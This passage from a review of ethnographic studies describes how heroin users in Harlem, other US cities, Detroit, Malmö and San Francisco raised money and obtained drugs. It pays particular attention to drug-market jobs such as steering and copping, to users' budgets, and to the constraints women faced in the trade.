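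The staff saw some of the reported activities. One man who said he stole car parts walked down the street with a bumper on his shoulder. Another said he had made $600 from a burglary and spent $200 of it on drugs, and he showed a field worker $300. Interviewers also compared each person's income with his spending and asked about any gap. At least one man couldn't account for some missing money and said, "I don't know. Sometimes I black out." Asking about gaps helped people remember, but it may also have encouraged them to make up plausible answers.

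The recruitment rule matters more for the question of idleness. Field workers looked for people who injected heroin or used methadone, spent most of their time on the street or in places such as shooting galleries, and committed crimes routinely. They were told to avoid too many "low lifes" and to concentrate on heroin users who robbed, burgled, stole often or sold drugs. They were unlikely to recruit a methadone patient with a job, or a dealer who stayed indoors and sold from an apartment.

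Johnson and colleagues tried to draw a random sample from blocks in East Harlem but gave up because of practical difficulties. They warn that their findings do not apply even to other opiate users in New York. Because they selected people for being active, their figures cannot show what share of Harlem's heroin users were active, but the figures are useful evidence of how active users obtained their drugs.

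### Work between the dealer and the buyer

Earlier researchers had usually asked drug users whether they sold drugs. On the street in Harlem, "dealing" meant handing drugs to a buyer for money, so someone who had spent all day bringing customers to a dealer could truthfully answer no. The Harlem interviewers found several such jobs:

- *Steering* is directing a buyer to a dealer.
- *Touting* is finding customers for a particular dealer, who usually pays for the service.
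- *Copping* for someone else is carrying the money to the dealer and the drugs back, so that buyer and dealer never meet. A person who does this is a *cop man*.

One person often did all three in a single transaction, so the researchers counted them together. They recorded other jobs separately. Some users rented out syringes, ran shooting galleries, or injected people who could not reach a vein. Others tested a dealer's heroin, held his stock, watched for police, or cooked and cleaned for him.

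Ephraim, a 30-year-old daily user, did several of these jobs. On 6 July 1981 he bought about $200 worth of heroin and $200 worth of cocaine for two local people and three visitors from New Jersey. He earned $15 in cash and $40 worth of heroin. The next day he stood outside a building where a dealer sold from an apartment, took buyers' money upstairs and came back with their drugs. He called it a slow day, but he made $82 in cash and $75 worth of drugs, nearly all of it from the dealer. Two days later he was helping the same dealer again, because the regular steerer had gone to Puerto Rico for three weeks.

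Mack, aged 29, worked in his cousin's shooting gallery and rented out syringes for $1 or $1.50. On one day in July 1981 he rented them to 30 or 40 people. He also bought about $150 worth of heroin for four or five others and received about $75 worth, half of which he gave to his cousin. If a customer had no cash, Mack accepted a "taste", a small share of the customer's drugs.

For daily heroin users, steering, touting and copping brought in about twice as much as selling, and most of the difference came as drugs.

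| Average yearly earnings of a daily heroin user | Cash | Drugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | $1,488 | $548 | $2,036 |
| Steering, touting and copping | $1,153 | $2,949 | $4,102 |

Across all 201 users, sellers earned about 33 per cent of the value of the drugs they sold, while steerers, touts and cop men earned about 22 per cent of the value of the drugs they helped to move. But the users moved two and a half times as much by steering, touting and copping as by selling.

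The case of Gaston, a 50-year-old daily user, suggests why more of them did not sell. He was a juggler, the kind of small seller Preble and Casey had described in 1969. One day he bought $40 worth of heroin, divided it into ten $10 bags, sold six and used four, which left him $20 ahead. The next day he bought the same amount but sold only two bags and used eight, which left him $20 short. A juggler needs money for stock and has to resist injecting it, whereas a cop man can start the day without money because the buyer pays in advance.

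Dealers also had reason not to trust heavy users with their stock. Tom, a daily user aged about 30, sold heroin and cocaine for a dealer and could keep $4 of every $10. He admitted that the money was always short because he was injecting all day, and this made the dealer angry. He did better as a cop man, buying drugs for other users. One day in November 1981, he bought for ten people, and all ten shared their drugs with him.

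This custom of sharing, along with theft, helps to explain why cop men received so much of their pay in drugs. Neville, aged 32, earned $50 a day for holding a dealer's heroin and counting the money. He also stole $20 to $50 of the cash and took $20 to $50 worth of heroin out of customers' bags. Blackie, another daily user, once accepted $200 from two out-of-town buyers, escaped across the roof and never came back. Johnson's *Taking Care of Business* describes the whole drug trade as organised around this sort of mutual exploitation.

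Daily users also received about $3,170 worth of drugs a year without working for them, nearly as much as the roughly $3,500 worth they earned by selling, steering, touting and copping. Some were gifts or shares of a friend's supply, and some came from "copping short", or getting drugs for less than the usual price. Daily users got drugs in one of these ways on 61 per cent of days. Johnson and colleagues count these drugs as income, along with drugs that were stolen or received as pay. Users who received gifts were strongly expected to share in turn.

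### Kitty's week and Norton's August

Kitty, a 24-year-old who paid for most of her drugs through prostitution, used about as much heroin as the average daily user. In the first week of January 1982 she used $50 worth on each of the first two days, $15 worth on the third, $25 worth on each of the next three, and $50 worth on the last. A friend supplied all of it on two of those days and part of it on two others, and she regularly bought at a discount. She paid $120 for the $240 worth she used that week.

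Her uneven week was typical. Many heroin users claimed habits of $50 to $100 a day or more, but daily users averaged about $40 on the days they took any heroin. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people may have reported the amount they wanted and forgotten the bad days. At least in Harlem, a habit was therefore less fixed than the word implies, and a user who raised too little money could often get by on less heroin for a day.

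Norton, aged 37, made money in several ways. He stripped copper and fixtures from abandoned buildings and sold them to a junkyard. He also bought cigarette lighters for $12 per box of 48 and sold them on the street for twice that, letting customers think they were stolen and worth $5 or $6 each.

On 10 August 1981 he used $55 worth of heroin. He bought $30 worth and received the rest for copping. Friends gave him cocaine and some marijuana. He bought two pints of wine, got a third from a friend, and persuaded a shop to give him three more and two packs of cigarettes on credit. He spent $34 in cash on drugs and wine. To cover that from lighters alone, he would have had to sell about 136.

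Three days later he blacked out for around ten hours. He could not remember what he had used between 16 and 20 August, and on the 21st he entered hospital for a week to stop drinking. He used no heroin there or for two days after he left. On the 31st he bought $20 worth and shared it with a friend. On 2 September he used $68 worth and also attended group therapy and counselling for alcohol. He took no interest in methadone treatment.

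Norton showed a good deal of enterprise during the month, but for long periods he was too drunk to work or was in hospital. An ethnographer who met him while he was selling lighters would not have seen those periods.

### A daily user's year

Johnson and colleagues converted the daily records into yearly averages. In round figures, and in the dollars of the time, a daily heroin user's budget looked like this:

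| In | | Out | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from crime | $11,000 | Drugs used, at street prices | $17,000 |
| Drugs received without paying cash | $7,000 | Everything else | $5,000 |
| Other cash | $4,000 | | |
| Total | $22,000 | Total | $22,000 |

Cash income from crime was $11,292, of which only $2,752 came from the drug trade. Drug income was $7,418, including about $235 worth of alcohol and cigarettes.

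The $4,000 in other cash came from jobs, welfare, family, friends and similar sources. It is an average for all the users, since the daily users did not differ noticeably from the rest. It also includes the project's interview fees, which made up perhaps a fifth of the total. Nearly 2,500 interviews at $10 each, spread over 11,417 days, come to about $800 a year per person.

The $17,000 is what the drugs would have cost at street prices. It includes about $13,200 for heroin, $2,900 for cocaine and $700 for alcohol. A 1986 summary of Johnson's book gives $17,000 as the cost of heroin alone, but this must be a mistake, because $40 a day comes to only $14,600 a year. Daily users paid about $10,600 in cash for all their drugs. They obtained roughly 42 per cent of their heroin without cash, more than the one-third Johnson reports for heroin users in general.

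The $5,000 for everything else is again an average for all users. They spent about $1,000 on food, $700 on shelter, $700 on family, and $700 on alcohol and cigarettes. Alcohol therefore appears on both lines of the spending column, which makes the total a few hundred dollars too high.

A better check is to compare cash income with cash spending, leaving out free drugs. Daily users took in about $15,000 and spent about $15,600, which is close for accounts based on memory. But the interviewers had asked people to resolve discrepancies, which makes the agreement less impressive.

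The budget leaves out about $1,400 a year in free meals, lodging and other goods. Few users rented their own home. Most slept at the homes of relatives or girlfriends and contributed a little cash or some groceries. The yearly figures are for a person who spent the whole year out of jail, although nobody kept records for that long. Free drugs are also hard to value in dollars, since a user who shares a friend's injection worth $10 gains nothing he can spend on food.

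After paying for drugs, a daily user was left with an income close to the federal poverty line for a single person, then $4,729. Johnson writes that few American entrepreneurs had more drive than these heroin users, yet most of the users were poor enough to qualify for public support. Many got none, partly because they had no legal address or did not manage to complete the forms.

### Daily, regular and irregular users

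Johnson and colleagues divided the 201 people by how often they used heroin. They avoided the word "addict" because many recruits went days without heroin, and the staff could not tell who was physically dependent.

| | Daily | Regular | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of heroin use a week | 6–7 | 3–5 | 0–2 |
| Number of people | 62 | 78 | 61 |
| Heroin used on a day of use | $40 | $32 | $24 |
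| All drugs used in a year | $17,300 | $9,800 | $5,200 |
| Criminal cash in a year | $11,300 | $7,100 | $4,500 |
| Drug income in a year | $7,400 | $3,900 | $1,600 |

The categories are rough. Norton counts as a regular user, although he took heroin every day in the week before he stopped keeping track. On average, though, daily users spent nearly all their extra income on heroin. They spent no more than the others on food, shelter and other ordinary things, and they used similar amounts of cocaine.

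The need for heroin may have made users work harder, or people who were good at raising money may have been able to afford heroin more often. The figures fit both explanations, and both are probably true to some extent. To separate them, one would have to follow the same person from day to day and see whether a larger dose tends to come before a day of hard work or after it. The interviews contain the information for this comparison, but Johnson and colleagues left it to later papers.

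Methadone also complicates the comparison. About 43 per cent of irregular users took legally prescribed methadone at some point during the study, compared with 11 per cent of daily users. Some irregular users were therefore protected from withdrawal even on days when they raised no money.

Daily users received something from the drug trade or from other users on 82 per cent of days, though a free cigarette was enough for a day to count. Crime for gain and paid drug work would cover less than 80 per cent of daily users' days even if no two of these activities ever fell on the same day, so at least a fifth of their days had neither. The minimum is nearly half for regular users and nearly two-thirds for irregular users. People may have spent some of those days at lawful jobs or selling things like Norton's lighters, but the shares are still large for people whom the field workers had picked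 because they were active.

The interviews also recorded money and drugs but not hours, so a long day of work counts the same as a day on which someone bought drugs once for a friend. Darwin, an 18-year-old who guarded a shop that sold heroin and cocaine along with sweets, said he was there 12 to 16 hours a day.

A few people kept working when they had no urgent need to. Ben, a 41-year-old daily user, and a partner burgled a drug dealer's apartment and took more than $16,000, the most profitable crime in the study. Ben's share was $8,235. He gave his wife $4,000, which left him enough for about 100 days of heroin at the average daily user's rate. The next day he was back on the street selling single marijuana cigarettes. When the interviewer asked why, he said he liked to hang out and added, "I don't like to be bored." His answer fits Preble and Casey's account, but he was only one man, and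 most of the Harlem users never had enough money to show whether they would have stopped working.

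## Ordered days in four American cities: the Heroin Lifestyle Study

The Harlem staff looked for people who committed crimes routinely and lived largely on the street. The Heroin Lifestyle Study, published in the same year as the Harlem team's book, described heroin users who were also busy but kept much more regular hours. Hanson, Beschner and colleagues (1985) reported the study in *Life with Heroin*. Its subjects were 124 Black men who used heroin regularly and lived in inner-city neighbourhoods of Chicago, New York, Washington and Philadelphia.

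Former heroin addicts interviewed the men in depth. A former addict knows the slang and the prices, and can tell when a story makes no sense. The men also had less reason to fear that such a person would despise them. But two people with the same experience can leave a lot unsaid, a problem Agar tried to solve by having patients act out their purchases. A man may also want to look competent in front of someone who knows how hard the life is.

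### The typical day

Walters, one of the book's editors, reports in the chapter on the men's daily routine that they used heroin every day and spent most of their time getting the money and connections they needed. They got up early and were "on the job" for many of their waking hours, which usually meant hustling.

The need for cash largely fixed the order of events, as in Agar's chain, so the drug came after the work. A man who injected once a day went through the chain once and often spent the rest of the day in quite conventional ways. Hanson and colleagues had not expected the men to keep regular times for fairly predictable activities, and Walters thought that in some respects they lived much as their non-addicted neighbours did.

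The men may have got up early for reasons other than discipline. Employers who hire by the day do so in the morning, when beggars and pickpockets can find crowds of commuters. Withdrawal also disturbs sleep, so a man who last injected at noon the day before may be awake at dawn.

On a typical day, 44.6 per cent of the men also used other drugs, including alcohol and marijuana, while the rest used only heroin.

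Some of the regularity in the Heroin Lifestyle Study may come from the way people summarise their own lives, because a description of a typical day leaves out the unusual ones. Norton, the lighter seller in Harlem, might never have mentioned his blackouts if an interviewer had asked him about his typical day.

Diaries avoid part of this problem. In *Heroin addiction and methadone treatment*, a University of Houston study, six heroin addicts logged their activities for an average of 8.3 days before starting methadone and 9.2 days afterwards. The logs cover 2,520 hours, which is every hour of 105 days, including sleep. While they were on heroin, their activities, company and surroundings varied little, and they lived largely indoors. This fits the regular days that Walters described, but not the picture of men who spend most of their time out hustling. However, six people about to enter treatment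 are a very small and unusual sample, and some of them may already have been giving up their hustles.

### Four kinds of hustler

The men most often named theft as their main hustle. Legitimate work was the second most common source of income. Others borrowed from family and friends, manipulated people, or sold drugs.

This ranking is by number of men, not dollars, so it does not show that lawful work brought in the second-most money. The rank of drug dealing may also depend on what the men meant by "dealing". If they used the word as narrowly as people did in Harlem, more of them lived off the drug trade than their answers suggest.

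Hanson and colleagues distinguished four types of hustler. An *opportunistic hustler* takes whatever chance comes up. He might steal a carton from an unattended van one morning and borrow $10 from his sister the next. A *legitimate hustler* relies on lawful work, such as unloading lorries for a day's pay. A *skilled hustler* relies on a practised skill, such as forging prescriptions. A *dope hustler* lives off the drug trade, like Gaston, the Harlem juggler.

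The types overlapped. Fields and Walters (1985), in *Hustling*, another chapter of the book, call most of the men skilled opportunists, a label that combines two of the four types. They found that a heroin user usually preferred a hustle for which he had the knowledge and contacts, whether that was stealing, selling drugs on the street, conning women, forging prescriptions or a lawful job. But depending on it completely was risky, because householders installed security devices, shops installed antishoplifting equipment, and any buyer might be an undercover agent. A man who knew only how to steal coats was in trouble when shops began to protect them, so they concluded that a user needed flexibility more than a speciality.

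Faupel (1986), in *Heroin Use, Street Crime, and the 'Main Hustle'*, put more weight on specialisation. He drew on long life-history interviews with 30 hard-core addicts who lived by crime, and explored the street idea of a main hustle, which implies that addicts tend to keep to one pattern of crime. Most such addicts narrowed their range of crimes as their addiction became more stable, and their main hustle required technical skill, social skill and good intuition. Similarly, figures published in 1990 on 768 active heroin users show that most earned the bulk of their criminal income from one or two types of crime, although daily users spread their efforts slightly more widely.

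These findings can be reconciled, because a man can have one hustle that pays for most days and several worse ones for the days when it fails. He will describe the first if an interviewer asks what he is good at, but the others if asked how he got through last week. His arrests may also be mainly for the others, since the police are more likely to catch him at something he seldom does.

Most of the men in the Heroin Lifestyle Study said they avoided violent crime, though they may have said so to make a good impression. Finestone's arrest figures from Chicago support their claim for assault but not for robbery, which involves at least the threat of violence.

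Fields and Walters also concluded that wider economic conditions produce hustling, which becomes part of ghetto life, and that heroin use belongs to the same way of living. They did not see heroin as the root of the neighbourhoods' social and economic troubles, and they wanted public policy and treatment to take account of this. If they are right, a man who no longer needs heroin after treatment still lacks a decent job and lives in a neighbourhood where people hustle.

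A study of heroin users alone cannot establish this claim, because it does not compare them with neighbours who hustle but don't use heroin. The Harlem figures offer some support, since even irregular users made money from crime and must often have had reasons other than heroin to hustle. But daily users made two and a half times as much, so heroin probably added a good deal to the neighbourhood's influence.

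### About once a day

Most of the men used heroin only about once a day. They adjusted how much they took according to its price and availability, and spent only what they could afford. Preble and Casey had described users who had to work constantly because heroin was expensive and weak. The men in the Heroin Lifestyle Study worked too, but they could take less when money was short.

This is surprising. If a dose of heroin prevents withdrawal for 12 hours at most, someone who injects once a day should feel unwell for part of every day. He may be able to stand it because withdrawal begins mildly, often with yawning and a runny nose, and takes more than a day to reach its worst, by which time he has injected again. People who take less heroin also tend to have milder withdrawal, and some of the men may have had only slight physical dependence.

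Suppose a man spends $20 a day on heroin and the price doubles. If his habit is fixed, he has to find $40 a day, probably by stealing more. If it is flexible, he can buy half as much for the same $20 and feel ill for some days while his tolerance falls. He may well do a little of both. Anyone who estimates addicts' crime by multiplying the number of users by the daily cost of a large habit, and then by 365, assumes that users never cut down.

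A smaller habit also makes it easier to keep a routine, because it takes fewer purchases and each one can go wrong. If one purchase in 20 ends in a theft, a fake bag or an arrest, a man who buys once a day has about a 30 per cent chance of at least one of these in a week, and a man who buys three times a day has about a 66 per cent chance. The second man could lower his risk by buying the day's heroin in one purchase, but only if he had the cash early enough and could resist using the heroin all at once.

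Some of the men may once have been "frantic junkies" who later settled into the more controlled use that the Chicago Area Project staff described. Because the interviews were about the men's current lives, they could not show how many others had tried to make this change and failed.

The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *User perceptions of occasional and controlled heroin use*, a later British study by King's College London, found people who had made such a change. It drew on interviews with 51 people and an internet survey of 123. Some respondents were dependent on heroin but kept their use stable, and some of these described earlier periods of chaotic drug use. Most respondents had jobs and looked after themselves and their families. The researchers had set out to study people who thought their heroin use caused relatively few problems, so the results show that controlled dependence exists,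 but not how common it is. They also suggest that the same person may be a frantic user at one time and an orderly one some years later.

### Detroit: between the working addict and the dope fiend

*I always kept a job* (2010) compares the Harlem accounts with heroin use in and around Detroit a generation later. It describes the Harlem users studied by Preble and Casey and by Johnson and colleagues as spending much of the day and night on the street, trying to get heroin several times a day. This overstates the contrast a little, because even daily users in the later Harlem study had many days without crime for gain or paid drug work.

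The Detroit researchers carried out 30 in-depth interviews and 109 economic surveys with active heroin users. Those surveyed were mostly middle-aged (median age 48). About three-quarters were men, 60 per cent were Black, and a third did not inject. Participants lacked access to regular legal employment, but many kept to a daily routine and felt they were managing their risks or had some control over their lives. *I always kept a job* places them somewhere between the controlled or working addict, who fits heroin around a job, and the "junkie" or "righteous dope fiend", whose life revolves around the drug.

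The article links this steadiness to the work available. Someone who lives by casual jobs has to turn up when there is work and stay on good terms with the people who may hire him again. If he is too sick or too high in the morning, he loses the day's pay and perhaps the next offer. Insecure work can therefore encourage a steady habit.

Age is another possible explanation. By their late forties, many people who could not keep a routine may have died, gone to prison or stopped using heroin. The researchers would then have met mainly those whose habits had lasted because they were manageable. In the Detroit findings, this is hard to separate from the effect of the labour market, since the same people had grown older while the city's economy declined.

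Where people lived affected how much of the day they spent getting heroin. *Heroin mismatch in the Motor city* used interviews from Detroit and other material to study how users travelled to buy the drug. Central-city residents and African Americans could find and buy heroin more easily and efficiently than white suburbanites because of where they lived and whom they knew in a segregated region. A suburban user with the same habit might spend much longer travelling, and so look busier, without being more committed to heroin.

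Draus, Roddy and Greenwald (2010), in *A hell of a life*, give a much darker account of daily heroin users in the city. They borrow the idea of "bare life" from the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who used it for people reduced to physical existence without political protections. They describe the men and women they interviewed as confined by addiction, poverty and gender. A user who visits the same few places every day may have a routine that works, or may have nowhere else to go. His sense of control is evidence of how he experiences his life, but he may also have come to expect very little from that life.

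## Women's ways of getting money and drugs

The Heroin Lifestyle Study covered only men, and three-quarters of the Harlem participants were men, so ethnographers of the early 1980s knew much more about how men hustled than how women did. Women who use heroin need money every day, as men do, but they seek it in a trade that men largely run, and many have children to look after.

### Malmö: working among men

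For *Taking Care of Business in a Male-Dominated Drug Economy*, Torkel Richert of Malmö University interviewed 27 women active in the drug trade in Malmö, Sweden. He recruited them at a needle exchange between 2009 and 2012 and sought women of different ages and circumstances. All had injected drugs regularly for years; 14 mainly used heroin and 13 amphetamine. Richert kept in contact with eight of the women for several years.

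Most of the women's money came from drug dealing, theft, burglary, fraud and selling sex. Most also had welfare benefits or a disability pension, and two had regular part-time jobs. According to Richert, the women bought most of the drugs they used, which fits poorly with older accounts of women who relied on men for their supply.

Men often paid these women less for stolen goods than they paid other men, charged them more for drugs and were slower to offer them credit. These disadvantages multiply. If a woman gets 20 per cent less than a man for stolen goods and pays 20 per cent more for heroin, she has to steal one and a half times as much as he does to buy the same amount.

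Small dealers often get drugs on credit and pay the supplier after selling them. A woman who can't get credit needs cash for her stock. Josefin, a heroin user, spent several years trying to become a dealer, but the men who could sell to her cheaply demanded sex in return. She gave up and instead sold sex to three regular customers. This gave her a steadier income and more say over the terms than sleeping with many suppliers would have. But it distressed her so much that she used more heroin to numb herself, which increased her need for money.

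Richert describes three strategies for dealing with these men, which some women combined. The first was to use charm or sex to get drugs, or more time to pay a debt. The second was to make themselves feared. Susanna, who had been robbed at home, stabbed a man who attacked her there, and had less trouble once the story spread. The third was to be reliable and attract little attention. Ylva sold only to a small group she knew well, let nobody else into her apartment, and always paid her supplier.

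Lisa, who sold heroin, took advantage of police assumptions about women by sometimes showing herself in the red-light district so that officers would take her for a prostitute. Swedish law punishes buying sex but not selling it, whereas drug dealing can bring a long prison sentence. A reputation for fair dealing helped women in the drug trade only to a limited extent, and those in middle or high positions usually relied on toughness.

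Like Gaston and Tom in Harlem, the women who sold heroin found it hard not to inject their stock. Most of the women had lost control of their drug use at some point. Some then diluted the heroin too much or missed payments to their suppliers, and had to go back to theft, fraud or selling sex for a while.

Most of the heroin users had sold sex, compared with only a couple of the amphetamine users. Heroin users more often described losing control of their use, and a few had come to rely solely on shoplifting and selling sex to pay for the next dose. Amphetamine users more often had a stable home life and could choose between sources of income. Johanna, a 27-year-old amphetamine user, supported herself by stealing copper and scaffolding with a group of men, who accepted her only after she had persisted for a long time. The drug helped her to work long days and nights, so her stamina is weak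 evidence of what a heroin user can do.

The women's accounts of the trade differed. Helen, a dealer, said the top suppliers cared about who could make them money, regardless of sex. Richert interviewed women who were still in business, so his sample probably underrepresents those whom men had driven out.

### San Francisco: fewer options as the years go on

Thirty years before the Malmö study, Rosenbaum (1979) examined how women's heroin use changes over a career in her doctoral dissertation in sociology, *Funneling options*. She published a book on the subject, *Women on Heroin*, in 1981. She and her colleague Sheigla Murphy interviewed women aged 20 to 53 in the San Francisco Bay Area. In a later review, *Women and Drugs*, Rosenbaum (1996) reports that there were 100 women and that 70 per cent were mothers.

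Rosenbaum compares a woman's heroin career to a funnel because her options narrow as it goes on. Many of the women had grown up poor, left school early and found only dull jobs, or had married young and were raising children alone. At first, heroin seemed to widen their choices by giving them company, excitement and something to do. Then the drug took up more of the day and they lost their jobs. Illegal work led to arrest, which made it harder to find lawful work again. They saw less of people who did not use heroin, and some lost their children. Each loss left them with fewer ways out and made further losses more likely.

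Most of the women had held lawful jobs early in their careers. One worked an evening shift at a convalescent hospital while using about $60 worth of heroin a day. She injected before work and, if necessary, again in the bathroom. Another drove a taxi, which she called perfect because she chose her own hours, could stop to buy heroin whenever she liked, and got her pay in cash each day. Few jobs were this convenient, and most of the women eventually lost theirs.

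Before turning to crime, many women pawned their belongings, borrowed from relatives with invented excuses or wrote cheques they could not cover. Rosenbaum then gives the share who had at some time used each kind of illegal work:

| Illegal work | Share of women |
|---|---|
| Prostitution | 62% |
| Drug dealing | 60% |
| Shoplifting | 26% |
| Burglary | 16% |
| Armed robbery | 9% |

The shares add up to 173 per cent, so the women had tried an average of nearly two of these five. Others forged cheques, and Rosenbaum's participants discussed this crime with more enthusiasm than any other because it could bring in a lot of money quickly.

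Working every day could mean very different hours. One shoplifter worked with a partner from nine in the morning until nine at night, driving between shopping centres. One stole items and the other returned them for refunds, and together they made about $200 a day. A woman who forged cheques visited two or three banks in about three hours and was then done for the day. A prostitute went downtown from four to eight in the evening and tried to make $150.

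Few of the women kept to such a routine for long. Rosenbaum thought most of their work resembled odd jobs more than an occupation, because withdrawal, arrests and missing dealers kept interrupting it. Walters portrayed the men in the Heroin Lifestyle Study as more orderly.

Withdrawal also reduced what the women could earn. One said that a buyer of stolen goods would pay $50 for a $500 suit if she looked well, but only $20 if he could see that she was sick. She would then have to steal two and a half times as many suits to make the same money, when she was least fit to do it. Men who paid for sex bargained in the same way. They might offer $10 or $15 to women they recognised as addicts, who had once charged $25 to $50.

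Rosenbaum's participants had been addicted long enough to describe a career of heroin use. A woman who took heroin for six months, disliked the life and went back to her job would probably not have been in the study. The funnel therefore describes what happens to women who stay addicted better than it predicts what will happen to everyone who starts.

### Supply through partners

In Rosenbaum's study, women with partners usually lived with men who were or had been addicts. Male addicts, by contrast, often preferred partners who did not use heroin. Many couples did everything together, including hustling and injecting.

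Some women had started out as a dealer's girlfriend, with plenty of free heroin. They might answer his phone, bag the heroin or take over when he was busy. But a dealer's stock is often purer than what he sells, and a woman who can use as much as she likes may develop a very large habit. If the police arrest him, she has to support that habit with few contacts and little experience. Julia, one of the women in Malmö, had relied on a leading dealer for her income. When he went to prison, she had no contacts of her own and did not know enough to replace the money.

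In other couples the woman supplied the man, since prostitution could bring in cash quickly and few men had a way to make money as fast. One woman told Rosenbaum's team that she would come home from a day of prostitution to find her partner lying around, waiting for the money to buy heroin. He would try to take the larger share because, he said, he had the bigger habit. When she objected, he hit her. He could stay at home only because she was working for both of them, but an observer who followed only him might have wrongly concluded that heroin makes people idle. Another woman said she had to make $500 a day on the street in Oakland, half of it for her partner.

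Other men opposed prostitution, and their partners did it secretly to have some money of their own. The women despised a woman who moved from one man to another for his drugs. Male hustlers were respected for their skill, but she was not, although it also took skill to find a man with heroin and keep him willing to share it. Living with a dealer could spare a woman from hustling, but she could have to hustle twice as much if her partner brought in nothing.

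### A mother's working day

One mother described an ordinary day to Rosenbaum's team. She got up, dressed and fed her daughter, and went to see which sellers were around. After buying heroin, she stayed out to look for regular customers who paid her for sex. She came home between five and seven in the evening, fed the child, got her ready for bed and injected again. Then she went back out to earn money for rent, food and more heroin.

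The mother Rosenbaum quotes worked two shifts a day, with her child's supper in between. The child made her day longer by adding to the bills and interrupting the hustling. In that passage, the mother does not say who looked after the girl while she was out. Some of the women could not find suitable childcare and left small children alone, which was clearly dangerous.

Caring for children limited the work other mothers could do. A woman who sold heroin from home could stay near both her supply and her children, but the police might arrest her or customers might rob her there. Some women in Malmö avoided dealing and other serious crimes because a long sentence would separate them from their children. Men in the trade also distrusted mothers, expecting them to talk if the police threatened to take the children away. Ellinor, a high-level dealer, went to prison instead of naming a man whose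 fingerprints the police had found, and lost her daughter as a result. Her silence earned her respect, and she too avoided doing business with mothers.

Some mothers put their children's needs first even when they themselves were sick. One woman, whose daughter needed expensive weekly injections for a blood disorder, said she went without heroin if she could not pay for both. Others sent their children to relatives, which Rosenbaum found most often among Black women, who had mothers, aunts and sisters willing to help. This gave the women more time for hustling, but it could also remove a reason to limit their heroin use. One woman said she began using far more after a court put her two-year-old son in a foster home.

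### Brooklyn and the dispute over choice

*Funneling options* attributes the narrowing of women's choices mainly to the way of life that develops around heroin. Lisa Maher's *Sexed work* (1997) gives more weight to poverty and racism. Maher spent three years doing fieldwork in a Brooklyn neighbourhood where drug use and AIDS were widespread, studying the economic lives of women whose options were already very limited for reasons other than drugs.

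Maher was one of several researchers who explained women's low positions in the drug trade by institutional sexism, a term that the sociologist Darrell Steffensmeier had applied to criminal groups in 1983. Men who hire for the better jobs choose other men. They also assume that women lack the strength or nerve for work that may turn violent. A dealer who needs somebody to hold his stock for an evening, for example, might choose a man who has done it before and turn down a woman because she has no experience. She then still lacks experience the next time he needs help. She may find only auxiliary work such as steering or touting, or sell sex instead.

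Rosenbaum describes most women as marginal to the heroin trade, although she found that 60 per cent of the women had dealt drugs. That figure counts anyone who had ever dealt, including a dealer's girlfriend who helped him. Some sold only pills that they got from doctors by inventing complaints. Richert summarises a 2007 review in which Maher and Hudson similarly concluded that women drew on many kinds of income, but depended largely on men for access to good drug jobs and mostly held low positions.

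Maher (1997) complained that writers on women in the drug trade either denied them almost all power to act or credited them with too much. Anderson (2005), in *Dimensions of women's power in the illicit drug economy*, argues that women do have power in the trade, because they provide housing and food, buy drugs, support dependent men and take part in sales, and the trade could not work as it does without them. In her view, this work also earns them resources that may help them in a later, conventional life.

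In *Women and Heroin*, Friedman and Alicea (1995) interpret some women's heroin use as resistance to what society expected of their sex and class, rather than as escape or retreat in Merton's sense. They think earlier interviews, including Rosenbaum's, can support this reading. However, they recruited their participants through two methadone clinics in the south-eastern United States, and most were white women from the middle and upper classes. Women from these classes could rebel by giving up a comfortable conventional future, which many of Rosenbaum's participants had never had.

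Both readings can describe the same day, because a person can choose skilfully among bad options. The mother who worked two shifts planned her time, knew her customers and sellers, and paid the household's bills. On Anderson's view, she was keeping a small economy going. Somebody who stresses constraint would point out that she sold sex to pay for a drug she could not easily stop taking, and would ask what other work she could have found that evening. The difference between the readings matters more when somebody claims that she preferred this life.

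Daily interviews like the Harlem team's could help settle the dispute if interviewers also asked what work each person had looked for, which offers they had refused and what the terms were. If men keep women out of dealing, women who look for dealing work should fail to get it more often than men with similar experience and habits. If women prefer other hustles, they should turn dealing down even when suppliers offer it on equal terms. Researchers could also follow women whose circumstances improve. A woman who stops selling sex as soon as she has childcare and an adequate income was probably doing it because she had to, whereas one who keeps dealing after she no longer needs the money may value the work itself.

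Josefin's experience is a small piece of evidence that women are kept out of dealing, since she wanted to deal and stopped because of what her suppliers demanded. Richert also cites a study of a different local market, in rural Missouri, that supports this explanation. Miller and Carbone-Lopez found that almost all the women they interviewed there had helped to make or sell methamphetamine, and very few had exchanged sex for drugs. They attributed this to the trade's small, family-based businesses and the long acquaintance among the people in it. The finding suggests that women will sell drugs when men do not keep them out, but it may not apply to heroin, because methamphetamine is a stimulant that people can make at home, while heroin sellers depend on a supplier.

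## Homeless heroin injectors in San Francisco

In *Righteous Dopefiend*, Bourgois and Schonberg (2009) followed people in San Francisco who needed heroin every day and, unlike most of the users in the Harlem study, no longer had a relative or girlfriend who let them sleep indoors. They slept under freeways, in storage lots and in broken-down cars in a district of warehouses and shipyards. Nearly all had been injecting daily since the late 1960s or early 1970s.

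The homeless injectors called themselves righteous dopefiends, a phrase Sutter had recorded in Oakland in the 1960s, but their pride in the name was mixed. Max, one of the group, said, "There is nothing righteous about dopefiends."

### Twelve years on Edgewater Boulevard

The anthropologist Philippe Bourgois and the photographer Jeff Schonberg did their fieldwork from November 1994 to December 2006. "Edgewater Boulevard" is their invented name for the district's main road. Bourgois lived six blocks away, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service.

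The core group usually had about twenty members, who lived in four or five camps. Fewer than six were women, and all but two members were over forty when the fieldwork began. Besides injecting heroin, they smoked crack and drank large amounts of cheap fortified wine.

Bourgois and Schonberg slept in the camps, recorded conversations and went along when people looked for money and drugs. They often wrote separate notes on the same events and compared them. They returned to important stories over the years, with different interviewers and when the speaker was in different states of intoxication. Where they could, they checked what people told them against records of deaths, jobs, military service and imprisonment.

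Watching users as well as interviewing them was important. Bourgois, Martinez and colleagues (2006), in *Reinterpreting Ethnic Patterns among White and African American Men Who Inject Heroin*, report that the fieldworkers photographed users sharing injecting equipment while the same users were saying on tape that they never shared it.

The book is less reliable as a record of how people spent their time, because Bourgois and Schonberg joined parts of separate conversations, shortened some events and moved people around in time and place to keep it readable. It shows how two men divide a bag of heroin, but a reader cannot use it like a diary to count the hours in their week.

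The researchers also gave people money, food and blankets. They had worried that this would be buying friendship to get data, but the group would have shunned anyone who never gave.

### One bag between two men

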